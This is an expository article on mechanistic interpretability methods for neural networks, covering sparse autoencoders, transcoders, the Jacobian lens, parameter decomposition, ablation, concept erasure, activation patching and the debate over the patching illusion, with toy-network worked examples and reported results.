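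The researcher chooses λ, the weight of the penalty on feature strength. If only one feature is present, at strength s, the sparse autoencoder (SAE) gives it the strength f that minimises (s − f)² + λf. This is f = s − λ/2, or zero if s is less than λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a feature of strength 1 comes out at 0.9, and features weaker than 0.1 disappear. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes reconstructions worse. Top-k SAEs, a later design, keep the k strongest features for each input instead of penalising strength, which avoids the shrinkage but requires a choice of k.

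Sparsity can also favour the wrong features. In the triangle, features 1 and 2 together produce the point (0.5, 0.87). Rebuilding it from w₁ and w₂ takes a strength of 1 for each, or 2 in total, while a spare dictionary element pointing at that point would need a strength of only 1. If the two features often occur together, training therefore tends to create an element for the combination, even if the rest of the model handles them separately.

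Bricken and colleagues tried dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features but found no single measure of which was best. Instead, they inspected the features, checked how often they fired, measured the reconstruction error, and tested the method on toy models with known features. They used a simple encoder because stronger algorithms might extract features that are present in the activations but that the model itself cannot read, whereas a sparse autoencoder's encoder is about as powerful as an MLP layer.

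### From a dictionary element to "Arabic script"

At the end of training, a feature has an index number, an encoder direction and a decoder direction, but no name. Bricken and colleagues named feature 3450 in their main dictionary based on the text that activated it. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this feature is active. The name fits strong activations much better than weak ones, since Arabic script accounts for 98% of the tokens with activations above 5 but only 25% of those on which the feature is barely active.

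The feature also misses some Arabic. It doesn't fire on the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article; another feature fires there instead. When the tokeniser splits a character into two tokens, the feature typically fires only on the second. Over 40 million tokens, its activity had a correlation of 0.74 with a simple statistical test for Arabic script.

Training used only the activations, so the feature's effect on the output is an independent check on its name. Its decoder direction raises the scores of tokens that form Arabic characters, and removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. When the researchers held the feature at its maximum while the model continued a list of numbers, the model produced text that fitted the name. No single neuron would have revealed the feature, because its decoder direction has sizeable weights on 27 neurons, and the neuron that correlates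 best with it responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

Bricken and colleagues chose this easy case because a computer can identify Arabic characters. For the other features, Claude wrote and tested descriptions much as GPT-4 had for the neurons of GPT-2 XL, using examples at a range of activation strengths. Claude also used each description to guess whether the feature would promote a given token, and was right 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

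As a control, the researchers trained an SAE on the transformer with its weights shuffled. Many of the resulting features responded to a single token, such as "file". The rest fired on seemingly arbitrary subsets of contexts such as computer code, and the researchers could not explain them. An SAE will produce features even for a network that has learned nothing, and some of them will look meaningful.

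### The part left over

The reconstruction is never exact, so the full equation has an error term:

x = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + ε

When Bricken and colleagues replaced the activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's loss rose 21% as much as it would if the whole MLP block were set to zero. They report this as recovering 79% of the loss. The largest dictionary recovered 94.5%. They warn that these figures may make the method look better than it is, because each further percentage point may require many more features than the one before.

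Setting the block to zero is also a very low baseline. A stricter measure is the point in training at which the model performed as badly as it does with the reconstruction in place. With just one layer replaced by the reconstruction from an SAE with 16 million features, GPT-4 performed only as well as it had 10% of the way through its training.

The error term ε may contain features so weak that the penalty removes them, features too rare to be included in the dictionary, and codes that aren't sums of directions, such as the onion representations in small recurrent networks. We can add ε back to preserve the model's behaviour while we study a feature, but part of that behaviour then depends on an unlabelled vector.

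### Transcoders

An SAE describes the activations at one point in the network without explaining how the model computed them. A transcoder has the same form but a different target. It takes the vector that enters an MLP block and predicts the vector that comes out:

MLP(x) ≈ b + Σᵢ ReLU(eᵢ·x + cᵢ) dᵢ

A transcoder is a substitute for an MLP block, with many more units, only a few of which are active at a time. A feature's encoder direction determines what in the residual stream activates it, and its decoder direction determines what it adds to the stream. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of several layers.

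A transcoder can match the block's outputs while computing them differently. For example, a gated neuron multiplies two weighted sums, and a transcoder made of ReLU units can only approximate the product by joining many flat pieces. Each piece might look like a separate feature that activates under a narrow condition, although the model performs one multiplication.

### Groups of neurons

Both SAEs and transcoders learn their directions from scratch. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, build features out of the model's own neurons with a method called semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation. They record the neurons' activations on a collection of texts in a matrix A, with one row per neuron and one column per token, and look for two smaller matrices such that

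A ≈ ZY.

Each column of Z is a feature, a list of weights on neurons. After each update, the algorithm keeps only the largest weights in each column and sets the rest to zero. Each column of Y gives the amount of each feature in a particular token. These amounts cannot be negative, so a token is a sum of features. The weights in Z can be negative because neurons in recent models have both positive and negative activations.

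Suppose three neurons have activations (2, 1, 0) for the feature "Monday" and (2, 0, 1) for the feature "Friday". A token with activations (4, 1, 1) then contains one unit of each feature. The first neuron belongs to both features, the second only to "Monday", and the third only to "Friday". Shafran and colleagues found this pattern for the days of the week, which share a core set of neurons and each have a few of their own. When they applied the method again to the features, narrow ones such as JavaScript and Python merged into a broader one for programming.

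The matrix Y also helps with naming features, because it records which tokens each feature came from. GPT-4o-mini described the strongest examples, and the researchers then generated five sentences that expressed the description and five neutral ones. They divided each feature's average similarity to the first set by its average similarity to the second, and took the logarithm as its score. In Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small, more than 75% of features scored above zero across different layers, and they did about as well as publicly available SAEs. A score above zero only requires the feature to respond more to the concept than to neutral text. Shafran and colleagues also report that their features steered the models better than SAE features or differences of means.

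The method used 100 to 400 features per layer. That is too few for a full inventory of a Llama layer, which has 14,336 neurons, so the method seems better suited to summarising what a layer does on a chosen collection of texts.

### The J-lens

TCAV starts from a direction and measures its effect on the output, while the Jacobian lens (J-lens) of Gurnee and colleagues starts from the possible outputs. For each token in the model's vocabulary, the J-lens finds the direction in the residual stream that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. Researchers don't have to collect examples of each concept, and each direction is already labeled with its token.

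To build the lens for layer ℓ, one computes how a small change to the stream at position t would change the final layer's stream at t and every later position t′. These derivatives form a matrix, called a Jacobian, which one averages over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂(final stream at t′) / ∂(stream at layer ℓ, position t)

To read an activation h, one multiplies it by this matrix and then applies the model's usual last step, which rescales the vector and converts it into a probability for each token:

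lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) h))

The output is a ranked list of words for each layer and position.

Averaging over prompts separates the concept from its use in one particular prompt. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, introduces the lens with the question of how many legs a web-spinning animal has. A model must work out "spider" before it can answer "eight". Suppose moving along its spider direction raises the score of "eight" by 3, but only on one prompt in a hundred, and raises the score of "spider" by 0.5 on half of all prompts. The average increase is 0.03 for "eight" and 0.25 for "spider", so the lens shows "spider".

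Two older methods, the logit lens and the tuned lens, do less well at this. The logit lens applies the model's last step directly to the intermediate stream, as if J(ℓ) were the identity, which works in late layers but gives unreadable results in early ones. The tuned lens trains a matrix for each layer to match the model's final output, so it tends to show the model's final answer even at earlier layers.

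In one test, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to silently work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly on a wall. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" and "math" at earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". In the last few layers it showed "edly", the token the model was about to write.

They also split difference-of-means vectors into a part made of 16 J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for only 6–7% of each vector's variance. They asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and swapped its choice for another before it answered. Swapping only the J-lens parts, scaled up to a standard size, put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainders at the same size. A difference of means may therefore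 consist mostly of material that has little to do with what the model can report.

The lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the model. It can also miss a variable that the model is using. Sonnet supplied an adjective when a passage called for one, but the word "adjective" appeared nowhere in the readings. The word did appear at three positions when Sonnet was asked which part of speech would come next. The lens might also miss whether a subject is singular or plural, since a model constantly needs this to choose verb forms but rarely has reason to mention it. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, endorses the main findings and predicts that the lens will have limited practical uses, such as generating hypotheses about a model's unusual behaviour.

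### Splitting the weights

All the methods so far work with activations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the weights instead, using a method called adversarial parameter decomposition. (Linsefors, whose case against superposition in neurons draws on this method, is one of the team.) They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents:

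W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + U₃V₃ᵀ + …

A subcomponent turns an input x into (V·x)U, the vector U scaled by how far x points along V. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. The method applies to both attention and MLP blocks.

A second network estimates each subcomponent's causal importance at each token, on a scale from 0 (removing it would not affect the output) to 1 (removing it would). Training makes as few subcomponents important as possible while keeping the output close to the original when the unimportant ones are partly or fully removed.

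In the version Goodfire published online in May 2026, the researchers applied this decomposition to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. Of the 38,912 subcomponents they provided, the decomposition used 9,972. On average, 205 of these (about 2%) were important at any one token.

The method's results depend heavily on which removals it tests. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to a word's score and another subtracts 5. Removing either one alone would change the output, but removing both changes nothing, so a test that removes all the supposedly unimportant parts together could lead us to treat both as unimportant. Such a test would also accept a lookup table with a separate component for every training text, each of which reproduces the model's output on its own text and is switched off everywhere else. This decomposition would be useless because we could build it without examining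 the model.

Bushnaq and colleagues therefore require that removing any combination of unimportant subcomponents preserve the output. The lookup table fails this test because its components for other texts interfere when left on. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the method samples some at random and runs an adversarial search, using gradient ascent, for those that change the output most.

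The prompt "The princess lost her crown" shows why random samples aren't enough. After "lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers searched twice for the subcomponents behind this prediction. They found a set of 6 when they didn't test other combinations, and a set of 150 with the adversarial search. For each set, they measured the probability of "her" while varying how they treated all the other subcomponents.

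| Treatment of the other subcomponents | Set of 6 | Set of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Removed by random amounts | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Removed in the most damaging combination found | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The set of six gives a simple but incomplete explanation of why the model predicts "her". Four of the six carry the information that the princess is female from "princess" to "lost", and the other two detect the verb "lost" and favour a pronoun after it. With everything else removed, the six predict "her" more confidently than the full model does. This higher confidence should make us suspicious, because the full model has other pathways that favour other words. The six do nothing to suppress those pathways, a gap that only the adversarial search revealed.

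The researchers think the same problem affects much of the earlier work on circuits. It may affect the 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found for subject-verb agreement, because they tested those neurons by setting all the others to their average values at once.

The set of 150 isn't final either, since the damaging combination still lowered the probability to 0.443. On ordinary text, the decomposition held up moderately well against 20 steps of adversarial search but failed completely against 320. Complete robustness may be the wrong goal, because an extensive search can find individually harmless interference that does damage when combined. Bushnaq and colleagues have no satisfactory rule for how much robustness to require, and the size of an explanation depends on that requirement.

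The decomposition is also incomplete. Using only the important subcomponents raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.99, the level it had reached about 9% of the way through training. The figure for the GPT-4 SAE is similar, but here the method replaced nearly all of a much smaller model.

One advantage of splitting a model's weights into subcomponents is that we can edit the subcomponents. Rewriting the output direction of one that responds to the start of emoticons made the model complete them as surprised faces. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved this with fewer side effects, but the edit needed no training.

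Someone still has to name the subcomponents by looking at the text that activates them, and the names don't always fit. For example, one of the four subcomponents that carry the information about the princess activates on female names and sentences about women, but also on a range of other text, perhaps especially scientific writing.

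## How can one tell that a model uses a feature it carries?

A feature can be labelled accurately and still play no part in the model's behaviour. Activations preserve a lot of information about the input, much of which the later layers may not use. To find out what a network uses, researchers change its activations and measure the effect on the output. This gives better evidence than a probe, but it also creates a different network, and it is easy to mistake facts about the altered network for facts about the original.

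### A network that ignores what it carries

Take a network with two inputs, z₁ and z₂, which are each +1 or −1, two hidden neurons and one output:

h₁ = z₁ + z₂, h₂ = z₁ − z₂, y = h₁ + h₂ = 2z₁

| z₁ | z₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 | −2 |

A linear probe can recover z₂ perfectly, because h₁ − h₂ = 2z₂, but the output doesn't depend on z₂. If we erase the direction (1, −1) by subtracting the part of the activations that lies along it, both neurons take the value z₁ and the output is still 2z₁.

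If we set h₂ to zero instead, the output becomes z₁ + z₂. The change correctly shows that h₂ affects the output. But the altered network's output depends on z₂, which the original's did not, because h₂ no longer cancels the z₂ in h₁. Someone who looked only at the altered network would wrongly conclude that z₂ influences the original network's output.

Real models also carry variables they don't use. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) cites a language model whose activations encode the moral framing of a text. A linear probe can read the framing, but the framing has no measurable effect on the model's moral verdicts because its direction is nearly orthogonal to the one that determines them. A probe can succeed even on an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that a simple probe predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from the activations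 of a BERT model with random weights. The probe can do this because the activations still depend on the words, and the words predict the sentiment.

### Ablation

Ablation replaces a unit's activation with a value that does not depend on the current input. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the unit's average activation over a dataset, and resample ablation uses the unit's activation on another input chosen at random.

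The choice matters when a unit's normal values are far from zero. If a neuron always lies between 9 and 11, later layers may depend on its being about 10, and zeroing it could badly disrupt them even if its small variations mean nothing. Mean ablation removes only the variations. But if a neuron is −10 half the time and 10 the other half, its mean is 0, a value it never takes. Resampling avoids that problem by using real values, though it can combine values that never occur together. In our network, h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 2 are both normal values, but together they give an output of 4, while the original network produces only 2 or −2.

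### Concept erasure

Concept erasure removes a concept from the whole activation vector, which makes it a better test than ablating units one at a time when the concept is spread over many units. In amnesic probing, researchers train a linear probe for the concept, remove the direction it found, and repeat with a new probe on what remains until no linear probe does better than chance. They then measure how much worse the model does at its task, and compare this with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, erases the concept in one calculation. It changes the activations as little as possible while making their average the same for every value of the concept, so that no linear probe can do better than a constant guess.

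Erasure can have a large effect when the model does rely on the concept, as when Schiffman removed the number direction from Llama.

But damage after erasure doesn't prove that the model used the erased concept, because it may have used a correlated one. Suppose z₁ and z₂ are equal in 90% of our data. After we remove the direction (1, −1), a probe can still predict z₂ correctly 90% of the time by reading z₁. LEACE must therefore remove the part of z₁ that z₂ predicts. The average of z₁ is 0.8 when z₂ is 1 and −0.8 when z₂ is −1, so LEACE replaces z₁ with z₁ − 0.8z₂, and the output becomes 2z₁ − 1.6z₂. When both inputs are 1, this is 0.4 instead of 2. Erasing z₂, which the network didn't use, has changed the output a lot and made it depend on z₂.

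Linear erasure can also miss a concept that the model uses. It stops linear probes from recovering the concept, but a later layer can still compute products and other nonlinear functions of what remains. A model's performance might not change after erasure because the model was using the concept in a form that no linear probe could detect.

### Activation patching

Activation patching tests a more specific prediction than ablation, which shows only that removing something harms the model's output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". We run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and save the activation of one component, such as an MLP layer. Then we run the model on the Colosseum prompt, but replace that component's activation with the saved one. If the model now outputs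 "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably helps to recall where landmarks are. Researchers also call this an interchange intervention. The prompt that supplies the activation is called the source, and the prompt that receives it is called the base.

We can also patch along a single direction d of length 1 and leave everything at right angles to it alone:

h(patched) = h(base) + (d·h(source) − d·h(base)) d

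In our network, patching along (1, 1)/√2 from an input with z₁ = −1 into one with z₁ = 1 changes the output from 2 to −2, whatever the value of z₂ in either input. Patching along (1, −1)/√2 never changes the output. With the right directions, patching distinguishes the variable the network uses from the one it only carries.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for those directions by training. Researchers first write down a hypothesis about the computation as a small program with named variables. For each pair of inputs, they work out what the program would output if one variable had its value from the source and everything else came from the base. They then train a rotation R of the activations, with the model's own weights frozen, so that swapping certain rotated coordinates makes the model produce that output:

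h(patched) = R⁻¹((I − D) R h(base) + D R h(source))

The matrix D selects the coordinates to swap. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of test patches after which the model's output matches the program's prediction. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives the theory behind such comparisons between a program and a network.

Much of the evidence on DAS comes from sentences that mention two people, such as Mary and John, and then end with words like "John gave a bottle of milk to". GPT-2 Small correctly continues with "Mary". An earlier analysis of this task found that some attention heads detect whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads, called name movers, use this to copy the other name. Wu, Geiger and colleagues used DAS to look for the position of the repeated name in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s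 "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). One direction in the residual stream after layer 8 reached 70% accuracy. A direction in the layer's combined attention output reached about 48%, but no direction within a single head scored above zero. Someone who tested the heads separately would have wrongly concluded that none of them carried the variable, which was distributed over many heads.

### Faithfulness and completeness

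When researchers claim that a whole circuit produces a behaviour, they usually test it by ablating either everything else or the circuit itself. Arora and colleagues measure the model's preference for the correct verb, m, in four conditions: for the full model M, for the circuit C with everything else at its mean, for the rest of the model with the circuit at its mean, and with every unit at its mean. Then, with each m averaged over the test sentences,

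faithfulness = (m(circuit only) − m(all ablated)) / (m(full model) − m(all ablated))

completeness = (m(circuit ablated) − m(all ablated)) / (m(full model) − m(all ablated))

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it preserves the whole preference, and a completeness of 0, because nothing remains without it. (The name is confusing, since a lower score means a more complete circuit.)

Both scores depend on the data. Let m be y times z₁, which is positive when our network's output has the right sign. On data where z₁ and z₂ are always equal, h₂ is always 0, so the circuit consisting of h₁ alone has perfect scores, with a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. On data where z₁ and z₂ are always opposite, the same circuit has a faithfulness of 0 and a completeness of 1. On data where all four inputs are equally common, both scores are 0.5. A circuit with perfect scores on sentences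 from a few templates may therefore be missing neurons that the model uses on other sentences. The scores also depend on how we treat the units outside the circuit, which is why parameter decomposition tests the most damaging ablations it can find.

### Activations that never occur

A patch or ablation can put the model in a state that no input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that this is hard to avoid. Suppose the natural activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Patching the first coordinate of (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), which is 1.41r from the centre and so outside the disc. Patching can similarly produce points outside almost any shape except a box whose sides line up with the neurons. They also found in practice that adding a difference of means,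 replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction and patching with DAS all shifted the activations away from their natural distribution.

Such a shift is harmless for many purposes if later layers ignore it, but it was not harmless in a small ReLU network they constructed. The network assigns an input to class A if any of three hidden units is active, and otherwise to class B. Natural examples of class A activate the first or second unit, never the third. Adding the difference between the class averages to a class-B example changes the decision to A, as hoped. For one of the two kinds of class-B example, however, it does so by activating only the third unit. The experiment appears to confirm that the direction moves examples from B to A, but the network never uses the third unit to classify natural examples as A.

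In an extended version of the network, the same patch makes the network output class A in one context but a third class, C, in another, where it would ordinarily be far from outputting C. An intervention that looks safe on the test prompts might therefore have quite different effects in other contexts, and we can't test them all.

Grant and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a term to the DAS training objective that pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended values of the variables. In a language model with seven billion weights, a small amount of this term made the patched activations more natural without reducing accuracy. In a synthetic task, training on such a term alone reduced the distance between patched and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007 and kept accuracy above 99%. The resulting directions also worked better on classes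 absent from training. Adding the term is a sensible precaution, but the researchers say that a smaller shift doesn't guarantee that a hidden route stays inactive.

### Later layers that compensate

Ablation can also miss a feature that the model uses. Let a unit a carry a positive signal z, and let a later unit b supply whatever is missing:

a = z, b = ReLU(z − a), y = a + b

Normally b is 0 and a alone produces the output. If we zero a, b becomes z and the output stays the same, so a seems to have contributed nothing. Makelov and colleagues cite evidence that language models contain such backups, which are ordinarily inactive but take over when an earlier component fails. GPT-2 Small, for example, has a class of backup name movers.

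Completeness can reveal the backup. With zero as the replacement value, the circuit {a} has a faithfulness of 1, but its completeness is also 1 because ablating a leaves the behaviour intact. Adding b to the circuit reduces its completeness to 0. Another solution is to freeze b at its original value of 0 while zeroing a. The output then falls to 0, and the size of the drop is a's direct contribution. Zeroing a and letting b respond tests whether the model can do without a, while freezing b measures what a normally contributes.

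Several pathways in a network may each be enough to produce a behaviour, so several incompatible explanations can pass the same test. *Dead Salmons* calls this general problem overdetermination and recommends asking more specific questions about the network, usually with more targeted interventions.

### The patching illusion

Makelov and colleagues found a more surprising way that patching can mislead. Suppose a network has two units, h₃ and h₄, and its output equals h₄. h₃ is 1 when a concept is present and 0 when it is absent, but it has no effect on the output. h₄ is always 0. The network's state is therefore (1, 0) with the concept and (0, 0) without it, and the output is always 0.

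Suppose we patch from (1, 0) into (0, 0). Patching h₃ alone doesn't change the output because the output doesn't depend on h₃, and patching h₄ alone doesn't change it because h₄ has the same value in both states. Patching both has no effect either, for the same reasons. But the direction d = (1, 1)/√2 has a projection of 1/√2 in the source and 0 in the base, so patching along it adds (1/√2)d = (0.5, 0.5) and raises the output from 0 to 0.5. This patch changes h₄ because h₃ differs between the two states, although h₃ never affects h₄ in the network itself.

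An MLP layer has plenty of room for this. In GPT-2 Small it has 3,072 neurons but writes into a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues trained DAS to find the position of the repeated name in the MLP of layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task, and in the residual stream after that layer. They measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of 100% would remove the preference and a larger one would reverse it. They also repeated each patch without the part of the direction that later computation doesn't read. (For the residual stream, they counted only what the name movers read.)

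| Activations patched | Fall in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its unread part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its unread part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the MLP direction had a sizeable effect, although patching the whole MLP did not produce the intended effect. Most of the direction's effect depended on a part of it that later computation doesn't use. The residual stream direction kept nearly all its effect when the equivalent part was removed. Overfitting is an unlikely explanation, since the test sentences used different names, objects and templates from the training sentences. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the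 MLP's weights with random ones. I find this their most convincing result, because it means that the effect doesn't depend on anything the MLP has learned. *Dead Salmons* recommends such comparisons with randomised networks for interpretability claims in general.

The same geometry helps explain an earlier finding that ROME, a method for editing facts, works even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored. ROME slightly changes one MLP layer's weights to make a model answer, for example, that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Makelov and colleagues showed that, over a range of layers in GPT-2 XL, such an edit has approximately the same effect as an intervention along one direction of the MLP's activations, and that this intervention stops working without the direction's unread part. An edit can therefore succeed by creating a new pathway through a layer, so its success is poor evidence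 of where the model stores the fact.

### Is it an illusion?

Wu and colleagues replied that these are just facts about distributed representations. They first objected to the test that removes the part of a direction that doesn't affect the output, using a small network from Makelov and colleagues' paper. Its hidden state is (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third, which equals x. Makelov and colleagues regard the third unit as the true carrier of x. Patching that unit from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. But the direction (0, 0, 1) splits into a part that doesn't affect the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a part that does, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along only the second part gives an output of 1.8, which is 20% of the original effect. The test would therefore reject a direction that Makelov and colleagues accept.

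The objection applies to more than this one test, as our first network shows. When inputs differ only in z₂, the direction (1, −1) varies but has no effect on the output, like h₃, while (1, 1) affects the output but stays constant, like h₄. Combining the two in equal parts gives (1, 0), which is the neuron h₁. Patching an ordinary neuron can therefore have exactly the geometry of the illusion, and whether we call the patch misleading depends on which directions we regard as the real units. We could say that the network does not use z₂, or that it uses z₂ twice in ways that cancel.

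Makelov and colleagues consider this second reading unlikely for the MLP layers. Their theory predicts such a direction in nearly every MLP layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream, and it would be strange if all those layers contained meaningful signals that happened to cancel. They also point out that although rotation can remove the ambiguity in a toy network, doing the same in a real transformer would require mixing the activations of different components.

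Wu and colleagues also doubt that the MLP direction succeeded in the first place. It flipped only 4.2% of answers in a model that gets 91.6% right, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. They argue that a fall in preference can be misleading, because halving a tiny preference doesn't change what the model does. Makelov and colleagues answer that several components often contribute to one signal, so three such effects together could change the answer. I agree with Makelov and colleagues here, since accuracy doesn't register an effect too small to flip an answer by itself. Wu and colleagues' criticism of the experiments on facts is stronger, because each direction was fitted to a single pair of facts and may only produce one particular answer.

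The dispute is narrower than the titles suggest. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the 2024 conference version of the original paper by Makelov, Lange and colleagues. Both sides accept the algebra and agree that a patch can change the output along a route that the whole component does not use. They disagree about whether finding such a route counts as a discovery about the network.

### Comparing a direction with the whole state

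Tanyel and Ayvaz offer a way to measure the problem without deciding what counts as an illusion. If Δ is the difference between the source and base states, and w is the gradient of the output, then for small changes patching along d has the effect

(w·d)(d·Δ),

and patching the whole state has the effect w·Δ. For any set of directions at right angles that span the space, the separate effects add up to the effect of the whole. A direction can therefore do more than the whole state only if the remaining directions push the output back. The largest possible effect of one direction is

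½(w·Δ + ‖w‖ ‖Δ‖).

With Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), patching the whole state has an effect of 1, while patching along the best direction has an effect of 1.207 and along the perpendicular direction −0.207. With w = (0, 1), patching the whole state has no effect, but patching along the best direction still has an effect of 0.5, which is the patching illusion described above.

DAS usually trains for a high probability of the intended answer, so it favours directions that bring this probability near its maximum. In six small language models, Tanyel and Ayvaz compared DAS with whole-state patching at 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region that the change of input could affect. DAS had the larger effect at 16,489 of them. At 4,300, DAS had a significant positive effect, though mostly a small one, while whole-state patching had none even in its most favourable context. In one film review,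 copying the whole state at a verb moved the answer by 9% of the difference between the answers to the two full inputs, while patching only the DAS direction moved it by 86%. Nearly all of the extra effect disappeared when they froze the attention patterns, so the patch had worked mainly by making later positions attend more to the verb.

Tanyel and Ayvaz could also change the size of the effect by changing the training objective. Patching the whole of the last state before the output has exactly the same effect as changing the input. Standard DAS directions in that state had a median effect 1.64 to 3.00 times as large, depending on the model, while directions trained to match the effect of changing the input typically came within 3% of it. A larger effect is therefore not better evidence that a direction represents the concept. They recommend reporting the effect of whole-state patching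 beside that of any learned direction, which takes only a few extra runs of the model.

The comparison cannot identify the right direction by itself. The residual stream direction that Makelov and colleagues accept also has a larger effect than the whole state (140.7% against 123.6%), and other evidence supports it. An excess means part of the effect comes from the method, but the rest may still come from the network.

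### Sufficient, necessary or typically used

These experiments test three different claims. A feature is sufficient if giving it a new value is enough to change the behaviour. It is necessary if the behaviour changes when we remove it. It is typically used if its variation on ordinary inputs is part of what determines the output. The examples so far separate the three:

| Feature | Does removing it change the output? | Can setting it change the output? | Does its ordinary variation reach the output? |
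|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ in the first network | yes | yes | yes |
| Main unit a | no, b takes over | yes | yes |
| Backup unit b | no | yes | no, it stays at 0 |
| Constant unit h₄ | no | yes | no, it stays at 0 |
| Direction (1, 1)/√2 across h₃ and h₄ | yes | yes | only to be cancelled |

Erasing the direction in the last row from the state (1, 0) gives (0.5, −0.5), and the output falls from 0 to −0.5. The direction therefore passes the tests for both sufficiency and necessity, although the concept never affects the output of the intact network. So a successful patch and a successful ablation together do not establish typical use.

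### Why steering is weak evidence of use

Steering tests only sufficiency. Adding a multiple α of a direction d changes the output by about α(w·d), which depends on what the later layers read and not on whether the model ever varies along d without intervention. Steering along h₄ works perfectly, although h₄ is constant on every input. In a space of thousands of dimensions, hardly any direction is exactly orthogonal to everything the later layers read, so a large enough push along most directions will change the output. Grant and colleagues mention experiments that multiplied feature values by as much as 15. The response to such a push may tell us little about a direction's ordinary role. An extreme example is Hewitt's direction that steers towards four unrelated tasks.

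A model may use a direction even if steering along it doesn't change the output, since a backup component may undo the change or the push may be too small. To show that a model typically uses a direction, we need to know that ordinary inputs move the activations along it and that movements of this size affect the output. Ideally, we would also know which earlier components write to the direction and which later ones read from it.

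Makelov and colleagues have most of this evidence for the residual stream direction in GPT-2 Small. The direction clearly separates sentences in which the repeated name came first from those in which it came second. The attention heads already known to produce the position signal write to it. It is also close to the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention from one name to the other, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. They calculated the second direction from the attention scores, without training it to change the model's answer, so its agreement with the DAS direction is fairly independent evidence. But they could make these checks only because other researchers had already worked out by hand which heads perform the task, which has been done for few behaviours of larger models.

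## Are single neurons readable after all?

Researchers could check the name direction in GPT-2 Small because others had already worked out what the relevant heads do. Explaining a whole model this way would require naming hundreds of thousands of units, and since 2023 most of the field has looked for nameable units among learned features. In October 2026 Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argued that the field had given up on neurons for the wrong reasons. Colleagues at Goodfire and two researchers at Anthropic published supporting experiments in November, and the first critics replied within days.

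The claims in this dispute are independent of each other. A model might need only a few neurons for each prediction even if nobody could describe those neurons. A neuron might also fire on unrelated texts but add the same word to the output every time.

### The car in the dog neurons

The case for superposition in InceptionV1 relied on a circuit that spreads a car signal over several dog neurons. Cammarata and Olah found it in 2019 and interpreted it as a way of saving neurons. Suppose a car raises three dog neurons by 1 each, while any one dog raises only one of them. A later neuron that adds up all three and fires when the sum exceeds 2 would then detect cars, even though no neuron in the previous layer does. Without such a later neuron, spreading the car signal saves no neurons. Cammarata now reports that nothing in the network uses the combination. He regards the circuit as ordinary generalisation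 and composition, and knows of no other published circuit with the structure that superposition requires.

According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's report on the essay, Cammarata now thinks the neuron for cats and cars, 4e:55, responds to a V shape that they have in common. In 2020, the whiskers and shiny car fronts in the generated images seemed to rule out a shared property. But an image optimised to excite a neuron will include anything that helps, so the whiskers don't show that the neuron depends on them. Pictures of a bare V, and of cats and cars without one, would be a more direct test.

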